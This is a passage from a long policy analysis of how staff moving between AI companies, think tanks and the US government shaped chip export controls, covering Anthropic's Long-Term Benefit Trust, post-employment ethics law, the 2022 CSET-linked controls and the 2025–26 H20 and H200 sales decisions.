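By the summer of 2026, some of the people who had joined the government were leaving. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month, and that Thomas Lind, head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, planned to leave too. The administration was losing technical staff while its officials argued about how to handle Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too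 slowly, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved.

Company leaders can also advise the president without leaving their companies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has traditionally brought leading scientists, doctors and engineers to the White House. Sacks and Kratsios now chair it. The Revolving Door Project counted 13 members in July 2026 and classed 12 of them as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. They include Andreessen and Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, which is building data centres with OpenAI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is also a member.

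PCAST can't write rules or approve licences. The Revolving Door Project calls it a way for the industry to lobby the president without lobbyists, which is a fair description of the access it gives. But Huang could get a meeting with Trump before he joined the council, so his membership may reflect influence he already had more than it added to it. The council's makeup matters more for the people left off it, because a scientist without a company has few other ways to reach a president, and 12 of the 13 seats had gone to people who had other ways.

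### Think-tank figures who oversee the labs

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was director of strategy at the think tank CSET when she joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She served on the board for two years while working at CSET. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky left the board the year she joined. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its board could fire the chief executive.

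In October 2023 CSET published a paper in which Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Sam Altman complained that Toner, as a director, should not have criticised the company in this way. The following month Toner and three other directors fired him. One of them, Tasha McCauley, held a post at RAND. Staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

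Critics usually worry that a seat on a company's board will soften a think tank's research. In this case the research criticised the company, and its chief executive objected. His objection still shows how a board seat could influence research, because a researcher who wants to keep one has a reason to leave out criticism, and readers would not know it was missing.

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated, and it matters more for policy on China because people from three of the main think tanks have taken part in it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who hold a special class of Anthropic shares. These shares let the trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees can also remove the directors they elect. They advise the board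 and management, and Anthropic must notify them before certain actions that could significantly change the company. They serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

Trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, who oversee the chief executive. The chief executive decides whether the company lobbies for chip controls, and trustees have no vote on it. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said it expected the trustees to focus mainly on long-range questions, such as whether management tests new models carefully enough for catastrophic risks. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

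The Trust's power over the board has grown as planned. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority on 14 April 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board that October, before the company's shares went on sale to the public. The Trust controlled four of the seven seats, including Liddell's, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

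Shareholders can also overrule the trustees. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without its consent, and Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the October filing for the share sale gave Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while the Trust kept the right to elect most directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together could override the Trust, which would take full charge only once enough founders had left.

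Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and take no part of its profits, so they gain nothing directly when a chip rule hurts its Chinese competitors and Anthropic's shares rise. They still have a financial tie to the company, because the post is well paid and comes up for renewal every year. When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic said it paid trustees only for their time and service. Press reports put the amount at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

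Jason Matheny was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had left the White House in June 2022, four months before the first chip controls came out, and was running RAND when he joined the Trust in 2023. He served for only a few months, around the time of the second chip controls, and resigned that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025. He had worked at the NSC, at the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and spent four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said he would bring national security experience to the Trust, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the same announcement that he had long believed democracies must keep the lead in AI. Fontaine appears to have been selected because Amodei wanted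 someone with his expertise, and there is no sign that the post changed Fontaine's opinions about China.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court, served in three presidential administrations and helped to lead the state's working group on frontier AI. He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation (Anthropic, 2026), which funds CSET. As a trustee, he helped to choose the directors of Anthropic, a company with strong views on a subject that both Carnegie and CSET study.

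Two other trustees left on the day Cuéllar was appointed, leaving him, Fontaine and the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Until Bernanke joined that summer, two of the three people who elected most of Anthropic's board ran Washington think tanks. Also in 2026, Carnegie, which Cuéllar heads, published its history of Biden's China policy, which covers the making of the chip controls. Nothing in the public record suggests that Cuéllar's position as a trustee affected the history, but a reader would want to know that he held it.

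Matheny's resignation makes the later appointments harder to defend. If running RAND was a good enough reason to leave the Trust, running CNAS or Carnegie seems like one too, since both publish research on technology and China. RAND does much more work for the government than either, and neither CNAS nor Carnegie takes institutional positions, but a trustee who runs a think tank still hires its researchers and decides what money it accepts.

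Cuéllar then moved into management. On 4 August, Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reported that he would leave two posts at Stanford on 10 August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said he would lead its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide, and that he had stepped down from the Trust. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026) noted that he had worked in Barack Obama's White House and would now have to find common ground with Trump's.

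Cuéllar went from overseeing the company to working for it in under seven months. The Trust is supposed to be independent of management. The lack of any waiting period between the two roles puts that independence at risk, because a trustee who might want an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was seeking the job. He had taken over a research centre at Stanford only a month earlier, which he would have been unlikely to do if he expected to leave.

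### What the ethics rules cover

Officials who leave government do face waiting periods. The main post-employment law, section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, sets three limits that matter here:

- A former official may never lobby the executive branch for someone else on a specific matter, such as a contract, licence application or lawsuit, if they worked on it personally and substantially.
- For two years, they may not lobby on specific matters that were under their authority in their last year, even if they did no work on them.
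- For one year, officials above a certain pay level may not lobby their old department on anything. The period is two years for the most senior, such as cabinet members.

The first two limits apply only to matters that involve identifiable parties, which general rules do not. Suppose a senior NSC official helped write the October 2022 chip controls, left in January 2025 and joined a frontier lab. The lifetime ban would cover any company's licence the official had worked on, but not the controls themselves. The official could lobby former NSC colleagues on chip controls from January 2026. Before then, the three limits would still allow them to advise the lab's lobbyists or make the case to Congress.

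Biden's appointees signed a stricter pledge, which extended the one-year limit to two years and restricted behind-the-scenes help to lobbyists during the first year. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that created the pledge.

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that covers staff on loan, also applies to other officials while they are in government. They may not take part in a matter that would directly affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Section 208 is broader than section 207 because it also covers rules aimed at a particular industry, so an official negotiating with Nvidia could not work on a new chip rule. The restriction starts when the two sides begin discussing a job, so an official who only hopes for an offer from Nvidia next year has nothing to report.

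Section 208 also applies to people who arrive from industry with investments. They can sell the assets, stay out of the affected decisions or ask for a waiver. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks waivers that let him work on AI and crypto while keeping some holdings. The Revolving Door Project reads his financial disclosure as showing that he stood to gain a great deal from deregulation. A waiver makes the arrangement legal, and it means that someone in the White House considered the conflict and accepted it.

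Sacks served as a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers that lets them keep outside jobs. The government can use it only for people it expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. The Revolving Door Project points out that he stayed until March 2026, well over 130 days after his appointment. That alone doesn't show a breach, because the limit applies to days worked, not days since his appointment, and checking it would require his timesheets.

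None of these rules covers a think-tank president who becomes a company trustee, or a trustee who becomes a company executive. The only safeguards are the think tank's and the company's conflict-of-interest policies, which outsiders cannot enforce.

### Scarce expertise and future employers

The argument for letting people move between industry and government is that government lacks expertise, a problem fellowships also try to remedy. A former chip designer might have spotted the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800 to China under the 2022 limits, but would most likely have come from a chip company and wanted to go back to one. A long ban on returning to the industry would put off many of the people the government most needs.

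Companies also benefit from these moves, and not necessarily in sinister ways. A lab with models that could help hackers needs staff who know whom to call at Homeland Security. The Revolving Door Project responds that skilled former officials could work for many other employers, so it is revealing when they help AI companies build political power. That argument is stronger against someone who becomes a lobbyist than against someone who runs a security department, and the tracker's total includes both.

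The more serious objection is that officials who would like to work for a company may treat it gently while still in office. An official who hoped to work for Nvidia would want looser chip controls, while one who hoped to work for Anthropic would want tighter ones. Because the AI industry is divided on these controls, the general prospect of a job in it can't explain the policy.

Officials also had little career motive to restrict chip sales when the controls began in October 2022. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and Anthropic was a start-up less than two years old with no product on the market. An official who wanted a rich future employer would have done better to please Nvidia than to restrict its sales. The officials who write the next chip rule have a stronger motive, because they have watched former colleagues join Anthropic and know how much the company is now worth.

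## How did former colleagues at one think tank shape the 2022 chip controls?

Several of the people who wrote the October 2022 chip controls had published on the subject at CSET before they took office. The controls are an unusually good test case because readers can compare what these people recommended at CSET with what the government did after they joined it. The recommendations roughly match the controls on chipmaking tools but conflict with them on chips.

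### What the CSET papers recommended

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan, who studied the chip industry at CSET, identified photolithography as the part of the supply chain that China would find hardest to replace. In this step, a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell the next best kind. Engineers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Khan estimated that without foreign tools, Chinese plants would eventually be limited to 90 nanometres or larger, while leading AI chips needed 16 or smaller.

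He was cautious about acting on this. Toolmakers would lose sales, at least for a while, and Applied Materials, the American market leader, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China. Companies might move operations abroad to escape the rules, and China might retaliate. An endnote suggested that if the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict the other kinds of tool in which they lead.

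Four months later, Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, took a much firmer position. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), they urged the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to stop licensing sales to China of lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nanometres or below. The three governments already required licences for these machines but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn calculated that controls on chipmaking tools would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Adjusted for the quality of the chips, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

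In the same paper, Khan and Flynn recommended that democracies keep selling China advanced chips for peaceful commercial use, and refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. These sales and the near-total block they wanted on chipmaking tools depend on each other. A Chinese company that can buy good chips abroad has little reason to buy worse ones from a Chinese plant, so the plant never earns the money it needs to improve. Cutting off foreign chips would give that plant a captive market. Supporters of chip sales make a similar argument today, although Khan and Flynn wanted the block on tools as well.

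Tarun Chhabra and four others wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), a broader CSET report on working with allies. It made ten proposals, most of them on subjects such as data sharing, investment screening and technical standards. The third was to "exploit hardware chokepoints" by controlling chipmaking tools together with the Netherlands and Japan. If that went ahead, the report said, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea should agree on the terms for selling leading AI chips to China, since their companies owned every plant that made such chips in volume. "Terms" could mean anything from a light check to a ban, but the stated aim of keeping China dependent on imported AI chips required some exports to continue. The acknowledgements include Jason Matheny, Khan and Teddy Collins, all of whom later worked with Chhabra in the Biden White House.

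Ben Buchanan contributed an argument for why computing power mattered. In July 2019 he told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls need both a suitable legal tool and a suitable technology (Buchanan 2019). A year later he described AI as a triad, which CSET summarized as systems using computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that summer, he argued that Washington paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power. A rival would find it harder to copy a chip factory than to copy an algorithm or collect its own data.

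In January 2021, the month Biden took office, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) still listed China's dependence on imported chips as a security benefit. Khan, CSET's main chip specialist, had therefore not been recommending the best-known part of the 2022 rule, which denied China the chips themselves.

### The commission's version

The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary advisory body created by Congress, reached a similar view about chipmaking tools at about the same time. By January 2020 it had recommended targeted controls on this equipment, preferably alongside the Netherlands and Japan, according to *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (Abdelhady, 2020). In its final report, in March 2021, the commission asked the US, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse, as a rule, exports to China of EUV machines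 and the next best lithography tools. It also set a goal for the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

Eric Schmidt, now a donor to CSET, chaired the commission. Its 15 members also included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, senior scientists from Microsoft and Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary.

Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET, so the commission's agreement with CSET isn't independent confirmation. But he held only one of the 15 seats, and the idea had supporters elsewhere. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was Trump's defence secretary, also identified chipmaking equipment as perhaps the best opportunity to slow a competitor's AI.

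### Into the White House

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and held senior technology posts at the NSC and OSTP. Chhabra had also worked on a project at the Brookings Institution, which published Khan and Flynn's paper. He joined the NSC and became its coordinator for technology and national security. Khan worked at the NSC on the chip controls and the CHIPS Act. Buchanan, on loan from Georgetown, eventually became the White House's special adviser on AI.

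Chris McGuire was a career State Department official who had worked for the commission but never at CSET, and he served as the NSC's deputy senior director for technology from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. He returned to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and then joined the Council on Foreign Relations.

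The fullest first-hand account of how the controls began is *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Buchanan says a small group began the work in 2021, and names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Collins and himself. At least three of the five had worked at CSET. He says they had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020 but couldn't prove it to anyone in 2021.

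Buchanan had been convinced largely by a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and others, several of whom later founded Anthropic. The paper found that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, was further evidence. A frontier lab's research thus helped persuade the people who wrote the controls, but it was published before Anthropic existed, and anyone could check it.

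The group also needed a senior backer, and found one in Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. He had never worked at CSET, but he created a new NSC directorate for technology and, by Buchanan's account, gave its staff a great deal of freedom. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan recalls people banging on his door to remind him about chip controls while he dealt with Ukraine, Afghanistan and the Middle East. Chhabra thinks having the directorate mattered. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that trade and diplomatic interests tend to win unless somebody's whole job is technology competition.

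Sullivan already largely agreed with the group. He had written in 2019 that the era of engagement with China was over, and by the time he took office he believed that technology would be central to what replaced it. He may well have wanted staff who already shared his views. If so, that is why the group's members were in the White House, and their expertise explains what they did there.

Alan Estevez took over BIS in the spring of 2022, about a year after the group began working on the controls. The White House staff needed his support. He had spent most of his career at the Pentagon, had no CSET background, and had his own reasons for wanting the rule.

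### From tools to chips

The aim had changed by then. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the idea of keeping a rival two generations behind came from the years after the Soviet collapse, when no great power was planning to fight the United States. During the Cold War, Western allies had not tried to guarantee Moscow technology that was only slightly out of date. He thought China now belonged in the same category as the Soviet Union.

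Officials had also stopped believing that dependence would last. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez says that China's practice is to learn a technology, undercut the market and then own it. Chhabra describes the same pattern. If China will build its own chip industry whatever happens, selling it chips only delays that, and China gets the computing power in the meantime. This only partly answers Khan and Flynn's argument for sales, because controls could still make the Chinese industry grow faster by giving it a captive market. Estevez denies that they did, pointing out that Beijing had announced its plans in 2015, but the announcement proves China's ambition and is little evidence of the pace.

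There seems to be no public record of when Khan accepted a ban on chips, or whether he proposed it himself.

The officials also emphasize different motives. Estevez's motive was military. He expected AI to speed up command, logistics and autonomous weapons, and he compared access to the best chips with having better radar than the enemy. In its public case, the government stressed nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan says that this case was entirely true and that the policy made sense even for someone who doubted AI would become very powerful.

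Chhabra was franker, saying that language models were a big focus in 2022 but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand. He added that such work didn't use enough chips for export controls to affect it much. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan likewise says that before ChatGPT came out, he and his colleagues were convinced AI would transform almost everything.

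So the government's main public argument was not the one that mattered most to the White House group. Governments often do this, and Buchanan had published the argument that mattered more to the group two years earlier. Still, it left critics of the policy arguing mainly about supercomputers and warheads. The officials gave these interviews in 2025 and 2026, when having foreseen the rise of AI reflected well on them. By then Chhabra worked for Anthropic, and Buchanan advised it and other AI companies. Buchanan's 2020 essay is the best reason to believe his account, because it predates the controls.

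### The rules of 7 October

The restrictions first became public on 1 September 2022. Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China, and the partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion and criticism, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

Sullivan explained the thinking on 16 September, at a conference held by a group that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips, rather than follow the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead. This abandoned the commission's own target of a two-generation lead. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* reproduces the passage. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who once ran export control policy at Commerce, called the speech transformational.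 A commentary that CNAS (2023) posted on 4 January objected that Sullivan had all but erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

BIS published the full rules on 7 October, and they covered people as well as goods. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that American citizens and green card holders could no longer support advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and that companies had to suspend some work there immediately.

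| | Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | BIS rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sell them for peaceful commercial use | Require a licence and normally refuse it |
| Buyers to block | The military and surveillance agencies | Everyone in China |
| Chipmaking tools | Refuse lithography machines for 45 nanometres and below | Restrict tools for plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory |
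| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Act first; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |

The government was less strict on chipmaking tools than researchers who later became officials had recommended, but far stricter on chips. Khan and Flynn had proposed keeping China buying American chips. The government instead accepted that China would try to replace them, and aimed to stay ahead in the meantime.

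### The argument inside the government

The NSC wanted broader rules than Commerce or the Treasury did. Buchanan describes his own position as "maximalist". He remembers a colleague telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the rest of them were dealing with practice. He now thinks it was right that the proposal had to get through a long process, since it affected a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and would cut the world's most populous country off from an important technology.

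Estevez says that for each major control his bureau asked what it was meant to achieve, whether it would work, whether the bureau could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether it needed allies and how China would retaliate. He also says officials considered the industry's two main objections: that selling chips keeps China dependent, which he calls "specious", and that lost sales mean less money for research.

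Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo approved the controls but never sounded enthusiastic about them. In 2024 she called them speed bumps and said that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". When The Wire China asked Estevez about the second remark, he said they both believed that controls work only until China can make something as good. The policy's stated aim, the largest possible lead over China, is more ambitious than that.

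Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made a different complaint, that she was left out of presidential decisions on economic issues with China, according to the interviewer who raised it with Sullivan for The Wire China. Sullivan replied that the Treasury had an important voice on technology controls, although Yellen's views didn't always prevail. Both could be right, because a department's officials can argue their case at every meeting and still have little time with the president.

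Some alternatives got less attention than others. An acquaintance in the technology industry urged Sullivan over breakfast to control older chips as well, but Sullivan decided that narrower restrictions would last longer and provoke less retaliation. He and his colleagues could also have used the foreign direct product rule to block sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools to China without those governments' agreement. He told ChinaTalk that this idea caused no "knockdown, drag-out fights" because most of them preferred to negotiate with allies. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China then doubled, and Sullivan now says he isn't sure what the right answer was.

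Hardly anyone seems to have objected that the government couldn't enforce the rules because BIS had so little money. Buchanan calls this the best counterargument he never heard. Enforcement was on Estevez's checklist, but he now says his roughly 175 officers were too few to stop people smuggling foreign-made chips through third countries.

The officials may also never have considered offering China looser controls in return for limits on military AI. None of them describes such a proposal. When The Wire China asked Estevez whether Beijing could have done anything to get the controls relaxed, he answered only that they would become pointless once China could match the chips. But interviews are weak evidence that nobody proposed a bargain, and the internal memos that might settle the question aren't public.

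### Closing the gaps

Nvidia found a flaw in the 2022 rule almost immediately. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for total processing performance and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the connection while keeping nearly all of the processing performance. Sullivan now says the connection-speed test didn't make sense.

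In October 2023 BIS dropped that test and added one for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. The new test also covers small chips that a buyer could combine into something powerful. Buchanan says that if he could do it again, he would use that measure from the start and restrict high-bandwidth memory much earlier than December 2024. The H800 was a serious mistake for a group whose influence rested on technical knowledge, because for a year Chinese companies could legally buy a chip nearly as good for training as the one the rule had been written to stop.

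The controls kept changing through 2024. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the US and Chinese governments repeatedly responded to each other's moves, and how gaps in enforcement kept BIS rewriting its rules. The White House group and the people in Washington who understood the details well enough to advise it therefore had to stay involved long after October 2022.

### Did the network make the policy?

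There is good evidence that the former colleagues did much to bring about the controls. Work on the controls started when they joined the government, and they had published the technical groundwork before anyone in the White House asked for it. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few senior officials were thinking about AI. Buchanan gives the group most of the credit for persuading them. He has an obvious reason to do so, but Sullivan, who had less to gain from praising his staff, also recalls them pressing him to act.

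Much of what they used already existed, however. Trump's first administration had applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch not to sell China EUV machines. Estevez and Chhabra credit Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, with starting this work, and Sullivan calls the EUV decision the model for what followed. Lawmakers had also been pressing BIS for years to publish a master list of sensitive technologies, according to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*.

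These precedents explain the tool controls better than the chip ban. Nordin (2023) points out that the Trump measures had hit individual Chinese companies, rather erratically, while the 2022 rules covered the whole supply chain. A closer precedent for restricting an entire country was Russia, which the United States and its allies cut off from advanced chips in February 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Officials could see from this, without a CSET paper, that such a measure was possible. Sullivan drew on the experience in his September speech when he called export controls "a new strategic asset" (quoted in Steinfeld 2025).

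The military argument also persuaded people outside the network. Estevez had spent decades trying to give American forces better equipment than their enemies, and he would probably have supported the rule whoever brought it to him. Sullivan, Raimondo and Biden, none of whom came from CSET, also had to accept it, so a few aides could not have made the policy without their bosses' agreement. But the bosses might not have thought of it themselves, since busy leaders mostly choose among the options their staff give them.

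Support from both parties is weaker evidence than it looks. It came mostly after the rules, so it can't explain why officials wrote them, and those officials helped build it. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that building a bipartisan consensus was one of the things he was proudest of. Republicans had their own reasons to be tough on China, but some of their agreement was his work. Not everyone agreed. A commentary posted by CNAS (2023) on 13 January, three months after the rules came out, argued that keeping China dependent on American technology would be better than cutting it off.

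Even without the group, the United States would probably have tightened controls on chipmaking tools, most likely through more restrictions on particular Chinese companies. The commission had asked for tighter controls, and Trump's officials had begun imposing them. A 2022 ban on selling AI chips to anyone in China would have been much less likely without people in the White House who cared about computing power before most policymakers did. But ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the rule, and within a year or so someone in Congress or the Pentagon would surely have asked why Nvidia was selling its best chips to China, so the group probably brought the ban forward by a year or two.

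That head start mattered less than it might seem, because China could buy the H800 for most of the first year. The change in aim may have mattered more. If officials had started later and kept the commission's target of two generations, Nvidia could have kept selling China each new chip a few years after its release. That policy would have closely resembled the one Trump announced for the H200 in December 2025.

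## Why did policy change course in 2025 and 2026?

The group behind the 2022 chip controls had left the White House by the end of Biden's term. Trump's officials loosened some of the chip rules in 2025 and were tightening them again by late 2026. Both changes happened under Trump, so they offer a better test of whether staff affect policy than the handover from Biden does.

### The case for selling chips

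The sales side, meaning people who want American firms to sell AI chips to China, bases its argument first on software. Developers write AI programs with tools made for a particular company's chips, and the most widely used are Nvidia's, called CUDA. Moving a program to another company's chips takes time and money. In this side's view, a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia therefore keeps its engineers on CUDA, and the software they write makes Nvidia's chips more useful to everyone else. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to turn to Huawei, which then earns the revenue, learns from customers' complaints how to improve its chips, and eventually has a product to sell abroad.

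David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that Washington shouldn't hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could hold much of it with an outdated chip. Sriram Krishnan, his White House colleague, proposed judging the AI race by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called the export controls a failure that May, saying they had helped cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

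The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they use different measures. By Krishnan's measure, market share, a chip sold in Shanghai is a gain for the United States. Those who want to deny China these chips compare how much computing power each country has, so they count the same sale as a loss.

They also disagree about whether demand or supply limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's total without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei has chips to spare, Nvidia's sale replaces one of Huawei's. The case for selling Nvidia chips to China is much stronger in the second situation, but its advocates seldom say which situation they think China is in.

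### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The diffusion rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, partly to stop China from getting them through third countries. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all objected to it, and the sales side thought it would push friendly countries towards Huawei. Trump was in the Gulf that week and announced data centre projects that the rule would have constrained. Huang was among the executives who joined him in Riyadh. Also on 13 May, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's best AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law. The new officials were trying to win customers from Huawei without giving up on controls.

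Policy on the H20 changed less directly. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit under the October 2023 limits, and its processing performance of about 2,400 was half the threshold. But its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. Sacks and Krishnan were already in the White House, and Huang had reportedly dined at Mar-a-Lago days earlier, but their views and his access did not prevent the licence requirement.

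Two things changed before July. In April, China began to restrict exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. In late May, Marco Rubio, who had become national security adviser as well as secretary of state, reorganised the NSC, the office that had pushed hardest for the 2022 controls.

Huang met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of a trade deal that included magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the ban a negotiating chip. Lutnick also made the sales side's argument that China should get enough American technology for its developers to become "addicted" to it. The trade explanation fits the timing better, because the sales side had been making its argument for months. Trump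 later bargained with another export control. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, Beijing responded with much wider rare-earth restrictions, and Washington suspended the rule in November.

Trump said in August that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent of the revenue in the H20 deal and that Huang had talked him down to 15. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. It also produced very little money, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. This was a problem for supporters of chip sales, whose plan required Beijing to accept dependence on American chips. They could reply that three years of export controls had made Beijing unwilling to accept it.

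Under Biden, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence. After the Trump administration banned those sales and then reversed the ban, Nvidia needed a licence, so the rule was stricter than when Trump took office.

Trump's approval of H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025 was a real loosening of the controls. The chip scores nearly 16,000, well above the threshold, and Biden's officials would normally have refused a licence. BIS set the conditions in January. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and Nvidia can't ship China more than half the volume it sells to American customers. Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import duty, which gets around the ban on export taxes. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He had considered offering Beijing a version of them in autumn 2025,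 but Rubio and Lutnick reportedly advised against it.

The H200 approvals were substantial. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, refers to documents showing that the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, however. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

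### Fewer people between Huang and the president

In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who drafted Trump's plan at OSTP, described how the White House worked in 2025. OSTP controls no budget and has no formal power over other offices. Under earlier presidents it was the NSC's "little brother". But Trump gave OSTP the lead on the plan in his first days back in office, and Ball wrote most of it himself. When other agencies' comments conflicted, he decided between them because he held the draft.

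After Rubio's reorganisation, OSTP took over by default the AI work it had shared with the NSC. Ball thought this strengthened OSTP inside the White House but perhaps weakened it in dealings with the departments, because it no longer had the NSC working alongside it. He estimated that OSTP had only 25 to 30 staff when he left, compared with the roughly 150 he had heard it had under Biden. He also said that White House staff had heavily influenced the Biden administration's chip controls, whereas the new administration generally left chip rules to the Commerce Department.

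Ball liked working there and was defending a system he had helped to run. His figure for Biden's staff is also second-hand. His account of the NSC is more reliable, because he inherited some of its work. In 2022 a proposal to change the chip rules had to get past a large NSC staff with a technology directorate. By July 2025 fewer people had the job of objecting, which made direct access to Trump more valuable.

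Ball also said that the presidential personnel office asked job candidates to predict Trump's position on an issue he had never discussed with them, and to explain their prediction. A fellowship may attract people who share its funder's concerns, but the administration directly tested candidates for agreement with Trump.

The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia's H20 announcement, included ideas from both sides of the chip dispute. It recommended exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also called for better enforcement of the chip controls, for exploring ways to check where advanced chips are, and for new controls on parts used in chipmaking machines. The plan kept these ideas from the restriction side even though the White House staff had completely changed and it was written by people who owed nothing to the old group.

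Huang kept his access long after the H20 deal. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, with White House support, according to Faisal. At a hearing this month, the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nobody who favoured restrictions could match Nvidia's combination of money and presidential support.

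### The sales side's advisers leave

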